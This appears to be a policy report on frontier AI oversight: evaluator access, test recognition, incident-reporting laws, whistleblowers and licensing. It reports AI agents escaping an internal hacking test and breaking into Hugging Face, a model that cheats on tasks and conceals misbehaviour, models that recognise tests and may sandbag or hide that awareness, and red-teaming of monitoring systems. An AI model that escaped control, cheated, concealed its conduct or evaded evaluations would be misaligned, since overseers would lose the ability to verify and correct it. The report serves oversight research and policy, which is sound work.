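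Thresholds can be as hard to interpret as measurements, and when one leaves much to interpretation, whoever interprets the evidence in effect sets the limit. Under Anthropic's own policy, one threshold is met when AI capabilities progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of the question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains a similar disagreement. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those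 models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

### Testing, red-teaming, audit and inspection

The Call's signatories don't define "testing" or "evaluation", and people use several other terms in public debate for checking a developer's work. A test measures performance on tasks the evaluator has set. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and look for failures that nobody has listed in advance. A METR employee red-teamed Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and two people from METR and Redwood Research red-teamed OpenAI's. Each exercise lasted three weeks, and METR reports that both found new vulnerabilities.

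An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification that draws on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited system audit to continuous checks that would hold up against deception. By that definition, even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries.

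Inspection differs from all of these because an inspector has legal authority to enter and look, whether or not the company agrees. METR's work with developers, however thorough, isn't inspection, because a company that invites an evaluator can also set the terms of the visit.

### What "sufficient access" could mean

The leaders want evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, brought about 40 specialists together in May to work on what that means. Its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there is still no shared operational definition of sufficient access. How much access is enough depends on what an evaluator needs to find out.

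| What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | How it behaves for an ordinary user; whether known tricks defeat its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards mask |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief, or anyone who strips the safeguards, could do with it | Whether the model is holding back, and why |
| The model's written reasoning | Plans to cheat, suspicion of a test, reasons for refusing | Anything the model does not write down |
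| The weights | Internal signs of deception or test recognition; effects of further training | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Company records and staff | Past incidents, gaps in monitoring, weak safety arguments | Whatever the company leaves out |

Queries used to go a long way. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) credits them with a useful first look at a model's safety, but warns that they now work less well for deception and similar behaviour, because models can tell a test from real use and adapt. ("White-box" access lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings.)

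Weights are also the riskiest thing to share, since each outside copy could be stolen. METR, an independent evaluator, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can avoid holding a copy of the weights by working on the developer's own machines.

Evaluators can learn things from company records that they cannot learn from any experiment on the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

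Giving evaluators deeper access does not always mean that the public learns more. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out sixteen days later, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster, which was partly a safety concern. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

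### When a model recognises a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it would otherwise, which is most serious when evaluators test for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. Ability tests suffer less, although a model can deliberately underperform. Similarly, a driving test measures a learner's skill well but is a much poorer guide to whether she will speed when she is alone.

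In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models could identify evaluations by giving them 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. They refined an approach that Needham and colleagues introduced in 2025. They chose the questions that drew the best performance from each model, and corrected for a bias they had discovered, in which the style of the model that wrote a transcript affected how test-like it looked. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its older relatives, and all three companies have since released newer models.

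Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and both are different from acting on it. The UK AI Security Institute examined the first two in a study of research sabotage, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Four models played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to do safety work badly on purpose. The researchers made the simulation realistic by copying the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This worked on ordinary coding tasks, where the best model, asked to pick the simulation out of a pair, was right only 62% of the time. On the sabotage tasks, models could still tell the simulation from real work. More realism will not fully solve this, because an obvious chance to undermine safety research is itself a clue that the situation is a test.

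The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but warned that a model with a tendency to sabotage might show it only when highly confident that it wouldn't be caught. Their evidence was thinner for OpenAI's GPT-5 because they couldn't read its full reasoning, as they could for Anthropic's three models.

Another of their results casts doubt on the easiest remedy, counting how often a model mentions being tested. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of the later Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet the preview was slightly better at identifying the tests when asked, so it may have mentioned less of what it noticed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model released this autumn, compares such remarks in tests with those in real traffic, and acknowledges that a model's silence does not show it is unaware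 of being tested.

Examining a model's internals can reveal whether it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard software benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Finding this required access to the model's internals. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. Ivanov, in a forum post on Anthropic's published safety report, notes that Apollo gave test recognition as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

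A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake. In their hacking exercises, Anthropic's agents made the more dangerous mistake of discounting evidence that their targets were real.

Tests also become less useful when the best models solve nearly everything in them. Such a test shows that a model can do the hardest task in it, but a regulator usually needs to know that a model's abilities are below a threshold. Sol had solved nearly all of METR's tasks if cheating counted as success. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. Harder tasks take longer to build, and checking how long one takes a person means paying an expert to do it, perhaps for a week or more.

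Evaluations are much better at proving danger than safety. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has that ability whether or not it recognized the test. Finding no dangerous ability is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have recognized the test and held back, and this evidence gets weaker as models improve.

### Harm before any release

Even a perfect test just before release would come too late to prevent some harms. Companies often start using a model internally, a practice called internal deployment, before they release it to the public. Even before that test, the model may be writing the company's code and running its experiments, and thieves can already steal its weights.

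METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

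The July breach happened during a test, four months after METR's assessment period, and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Evaluators have to let a model use a dangerous ability to measure it, so a law that required more testing without rules for containing the tests could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how little an outside evaluator may see. METR knew that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how openly it did so and by OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, which had brought several incidents to light. Within three weeks, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, during tests that those monitors did not cover. Sol was among the models involved. METR had recognised this limit, writing that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether models are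 learning to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to a company's systems.

The investigation afterwards was also limited. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the investigators could not read everything and relied heavily on Sol itself for the analysis. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. Jackson and Ford give the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune reported a single week.

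Some campaigners want the duty to start earlier. In a September letter to the US Senate, published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies called for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Internal deployment has no launch date, so it is hard to say when that examination should happen. Developers run a model throughout its training and produce many versions, and fully evaluating each one would greatly slow research. METR's pilot suggests a way around this. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of each model at release, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A regulator could combine such periodic reviews with a check before staff first use a new model as an agent on company systems.

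### Current law and voluntary agreements

The European Union, whose Commission president signed the Call, already has part of what the leaders asked for. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so, which is closer to inspection than anything in the White House accord.

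Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, they commit to bring in independent external evaluators before putting a model on the market. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed and for a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The Code leaves room for interpretation about what counts as appropriate access for evaluators. To reduce this ambiguity, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) proposes levels of access intended to match the Code's different standards.

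European law has a gap for models used only inside the company that developed them, and the July breach involved such a model. The Act applies when a developer places a model on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. The evaluation duties would probably not apply to an unreleased research model in a Californian laboratory until after its agents had broken into someone's servers.

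Britain and the United States rely on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute also tests models with developers' consent, but that consent may not cover everything. The institute could not read GPT-5's reasoning, for example. A foreign evaluator may also need the US government's consent. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. If such an order covered evaluators, they would lose access even if the developer was willing to provide it.

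Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed something similar in July, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR staff now get "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its own risk assessments. The Government of the Netherlands records that the signatories in Paris also recognised the role of an existing international network of evaluators in making methods and results more comparable. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), President Macron said after the talks that the participants had committed to improving independent,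 public assessments of the most advanced models.

Outsiders usually can't test a model before its release unless the developer cooperates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR tests models without the developer only after release.

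METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and depends on their goodwill. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged how this affected its work. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR pushed back on relatively few redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but a public body with a legal right of entry would not have had to make those compromises.

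### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk to an evaluator. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, OpenAI says an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it has not been more specific. It denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

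The three dismissed researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three fear that OpenAI's statements about the case have discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let third-party monitors work inside it.

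Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needed. OpenAI does not appear to have cut METR off, since on 22 October METR published the results of its three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring systems. But evaluators learn a great deal from employees who volunteer what the official documents omit, and employees now have reason to hesitate. If a statute defined what staff may tell an accredited evaluator, the employer would no longer be the only judge of whether they had said too much. The confidential channels promised in Paris might help with serious concerns about systemic risk, but they would not replace routine conversations between engineers and evaluators.

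### Whether evaluation is ready to be compulsory

The best case for waiting comes from Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the July breach. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim to check, and AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about their safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to know whether training merely taught it to do well on that benchmark.

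Making such tests compulsory could do harm. The law might fix this year's testing methods in place while models outgrow them. Companies could treat a pass as proof of safety and cite it in court after an accident. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. By its own account, METR alone has worked with five large developers, is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If every developer suddenly needed an evaluator, some would find a lenient one.

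Supporters of a mandate answer that the alternative is to trust the developers. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) credited OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing their incidents, but argued that the public has no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Evaluations, though imperfect, have already found important problems, including Sol's cheating, weaknesses in two companies' monitoring and an unsupported conclusion in a risk report. In each case the developer allowed the evaluation, and a careless company would have the most reason to refuse.

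The supporters have the stronger argument on access. Cotra's objection works against a law with a fixed list of tests and a pass mark, but is much weaker against a duty to admit evaluators, show them records and let them publish. She also argues that standards cannot grow out of opaque judgement, which is a reason to introduce that duty soon. A voluntary system produces this opacity because companies can redact the evidence that other researchers would need to improve the methods. The shortage of evaluators is a constraint, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a mandate could start with them. Legislators cannot yet write a credible pass mark for loss-of-control risk, but they could require a developer to open its systems to evaluators before using a new model internally, and deny it a veto over their conclusions.

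## Incident reporting and early warning

Outside evaluators examine a model for a few days or weeks at a time, so they can miss accidents that happen between evaluations. Incident reporting covers these periods by requiring whoever learns of an accident to tell an authority that can act on it. In September the leaders asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents but did not define the term, and the definition largely determines which incidents authorities will hear about.

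### Serious incidents, near misses and precursor signals

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes grave harm, such as deaths or the failure of a power grid. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but didn't, because of luck or because someone stepped in. A precursor signal is a sign that a serious incident has become more likely, such as an alarm showing that agents in a test have reached the internet.

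The aviation industry learned the value of sharing reports of near misses from a crash. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. On 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The OpenAI agents' first access to the internet in May and the alarm of 27 June were precursor signals. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a serious incident if the definition includes intrusions into other companies' systems, but at most a near miss if it requires that someone be hurt. Under a law limited to serious incidents, the authorities would receive no reports until the harm was done, but requiring reports of every precursor could overwhelm them, because evaluators deliberately provoke bad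 behaviour in tests.

### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report four types of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or bodily injury, one caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a precursor to such harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. The duty is therefore narrower than *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026)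 suggests in saying that "injuries or damages" trigger a report. Property damage alone counts only if it exceeds a billion dollars.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader and included a rule for near misses, which the state later dropped. The rule covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause.

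In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code of Practice adds deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

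| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
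| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Public? | No | No routine publication | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

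The figures for New York's penalties come from Braidwood, who runs the compliance firm GLACIS. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, at least in the version of the law compared in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This gives the developer some control over when the 72 hours begin, because it can keep investigating before it decides.

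A Californian report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model (statute text, Counsel Stack). The state can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but the public has no right to see it. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

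Every three months, developers also send California their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The assessments could alert officials to a danger before an accident, but if a company has misjudged a danger, its assessment will contain the same mistake.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Nobody was physically hurt. California did not require OpenAI to report the breach, which the state said fell below SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If the agents had injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August, fifteen days after it linked them to the attack. The law's clause on deception comes closest to covering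 the breach, but OpenAI could have argued that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour.

The RAISE Act was not yet in effect, and its threshold would probably have excluded the breach too. If the breach had been reportable, the 72-hour reporting period would have ended on 23 July.

Whether European rules required OpenAI to report the attack is less clear. The Act does not cover the unreleased model that ran most of the agents, so any duty to report would have depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's small part in the attack and on whether OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe. If it was, then as a signatory of the Code, OpenAI should arguably have reported a serious cybersecurity breach by 25 July, though the Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to do so.

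OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a duty to report the break-in would have added little. A duty to report early warning signs could have mattered much more. A 72-hour limit starting from the alarm on 27 June would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the first command ran on a Hugging Face server. California's fifteen-day limit would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. But the staff on call that June judged that the test could continue, so they probably would not have reported the alarm.

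SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but the victim, Hugging Face, could not have filled the gap. It knew about the intrusion by 16 July, but not whose model was responsible. The maintainers of RubyGems waited four months to learn whose model was responsible in their case. A deadline that starts at discovery also favours a company that doesn't look very hard for incidents. In August, OpenAI itself, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, proposed a remedy by asking California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

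California has since pursued OpenAI by other means. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed details of the company's model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit may change how OpenAI behaves, but it came four months after the breach.

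### The channel between Washington and Beijing

None of these laws entitles a government elsewhere to a warning. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health-insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions the case alongside the most ambitious attempt so far to have states warn each other.

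Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". China's commerce ministry counted a discussion at that month's trade talks as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments promised another exchange in November.

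It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and hoped to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

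Bessent described a more specific result, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control of the technology. None of the three reports mentions the incident channel.

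Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would justify an alert or what the recipient should do. It cites Christopher LaRoche, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American company's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry in July, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the American government. A prompt call might have calmed matters, but only if Washington knew whose agents they were, and OpenAI itself took a week to work that out in July.

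Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start talking regularly before a crisis. This is sensible, because officials are unlikely to trust a warning from counterparts with whom they have never exchanged routine messages.

The Paris declaration's signatories, who include neither the United States nor China, call rapid alert systems "essential" and want to build them on existing cybersecurity arrangements. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, they also see value in a common classification of incidents and in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which goes further than the American laws. But the declaration is vaguer than those laws, with no named recipient for alerts and no deadline for sending them.

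### Precedents from nuclear power and aviation

In April 1986 workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms with contamination from outside the plant. The source was Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only that evening. Within five months states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith" any countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when an accident causes or may cause a release of radioactive material that matters for safety in another country. The notification must include the time, place and nature of the accident. Each state names a contact point, and the agency's own is available around the clock.

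The US–China channel has no published equivalent of these provisions, but the two governments could write them in a few pages. Detecting unreported incidents would be harder. A state that hides a nuclear accident can expect its neighbours to detect the radiation, whereas an AI agent's intrusion may look like any other hacking. Governments could make these intrusions easier to identify by requiring developers to keep logs that let investigators trace an attack to a particular model.

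Aviation's system for confidential reports is a better model for near misses. The US Federal Aviation Administration began collecting such reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over. Its analysts remove identifying details and send out warnings about hazards. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

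Pilots report safety problems because the body that receives their reports cannot punish them, they gain nothing by staying silent, and they see warnings drawn from other people's reports. AI developers have less reason to report. In California, they report to the state, whose attorney general can sue them, and other companies may learn nothing from the reports until the annual summary. A separate body could collect near-miss reports from developers and individual engineers, remove the names, and circulate the lessons quickly. Developers would still have to report serious incidents to the regulator.

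### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies' lawyers worry that an incident report will be treated as an admission of fault. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failures and then faced a subpoena and a lawsuit, and its rivals will have noticed. If disclosure leads to litigation, companies will disclose as little as they can. Supporters of reporting would protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A legislature can stop plaintiffs from using a report as evidence while leaving them free to prove the same facts from other records. Complete immunity would go too far, since a careless company could escape liability by filing a report.

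Reports can also expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. A description of how an agent escaped its sandbox could help an attacker, and an alert to Beijing might reveal what an unreleased American model can do. Cybersecurity researchers handle a similar problem by telling the software's maker about a flaw first and publishing it once it is fixed. AI regulators could give the technical details to the victim and other developers immediately, and a shorter account to the public. This works less well between rival governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of information that isn't sensitive. In a first alert, a government might say only that an accident is under way, that nobody ordered it, and which systems are at risk.

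Another objection is cost. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that OpenAI's proposals could protect its lead by burdening competitors. The monitoring that OpenAI wants California to require would be expensive, but reporting costs little, and SB 53 requires a report of little more than a paragraph. Legislators could therefore extend the reporting requirement to smaller developers without imposing all of the monitoring on them.

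### Protection for whistleblowers

Every deadline depends on the company recognising an incident and admitting it, and employees may know when it has failed to do so. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

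These provisions cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see a strange message board on an internal server may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts. The provisions also don't protect reports to independent evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his conversations with METR. Even if that is true, SB 53's special protection would not cover those conversations, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

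The main requirements of the original New York bill included a ban on firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final Act lacks protections like California's, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an encrypted channel for anonymous tips.

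The governments that signed in Paris promised channels for people with "reasonable grounds" for concern about "systemic risks". That could protect people who report a danger even when no law has been broken. Such protection matters because California did not require the July breach to be reported. To keep the promise, each government would need to name an office that understands the technical evidence and can act on it.

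## Licensing of developers and models

A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Licensing applies earlier than incident reporting because a developer has to convince the authority before acting. The leaders' Call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, contains no request for licences. Yoshua Bengio asked for them two days later, at what Stanciuc describes as the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

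*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to carry liability insurance and show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. The Future of Life Institute also wants licences before development and before release, but its wording is stricter. Aguirre would force companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe. No drug regulator asks for a guarantee, and an authority that took the word literally could not license any frontier model today.

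At the same meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a position close to Bengio's. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. A licence differs in that someone other than the company judges the evidence.

### Types of permission

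People often use "licensing" for several weaker arrangements. Notification only requires a developer to inform the authority. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but it need not wait for a reply. Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list, which helps inspectors find it later. Certification means that an expert body states that a product or organisation meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company without the certificate can still trade unless a law requires the certificate. A voluntary commitment, like the White House accord, lasts as long as the company chooses to keep it.

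Licences also differ in what they permit, and the July breach at Hugging Face shows why this matters.

| What the authority licenses | What it has to decide | Equivalent in another industry | Would it have covered OpenAI's escaped agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Whether the developer has the staff, security and discipline to handle dangerous models | An airline's operating certificate | Yes |
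| A training run | Whether it is safe to create the model | Permission to start testing a drug in people | Probably, if the law covered research models |
| A model | Whether it is safe to release | Approval to sell a drug | Not the main one, which OpenAI never planned to release |
| A use | Whether a model may do a particular job | Approval of a drug for a particular disease | Only if internal testing counted as a use |

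Most American proposals concern the release of models, so they would not have covered most of the agents. A company licence would have let a regulator set rules for everything OpenAI did with its models, including when staff must stop a test. But suspending the licence could close a large business, and a regulator might hesitate to do that over one bad test. The regulator would therefore also need to issue narrower permissions, which it could refuse without closing the company. Licensing every use of a general-purpose model is impractical, but licensing makes sense for a few uses, such as running a power grid.

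### An imagined application

A company with an operating licence would file a training plan before training a model more capable than any it has built. The plan would state how much computing power and which methods the company will use, what abilities it expects the model to have, and when it will pause to test. The regulator would also need results from smaller models to check the forecast, an outside audit of the company's security, its incident record, and a drill showing that staff can stop the run. Developers predict overall performance fairly well but particular abilities badly, so a sensible regulator would approve training only up to the next pause, then review the test results before letting the run continue or allowing staff to use the model as an agent.

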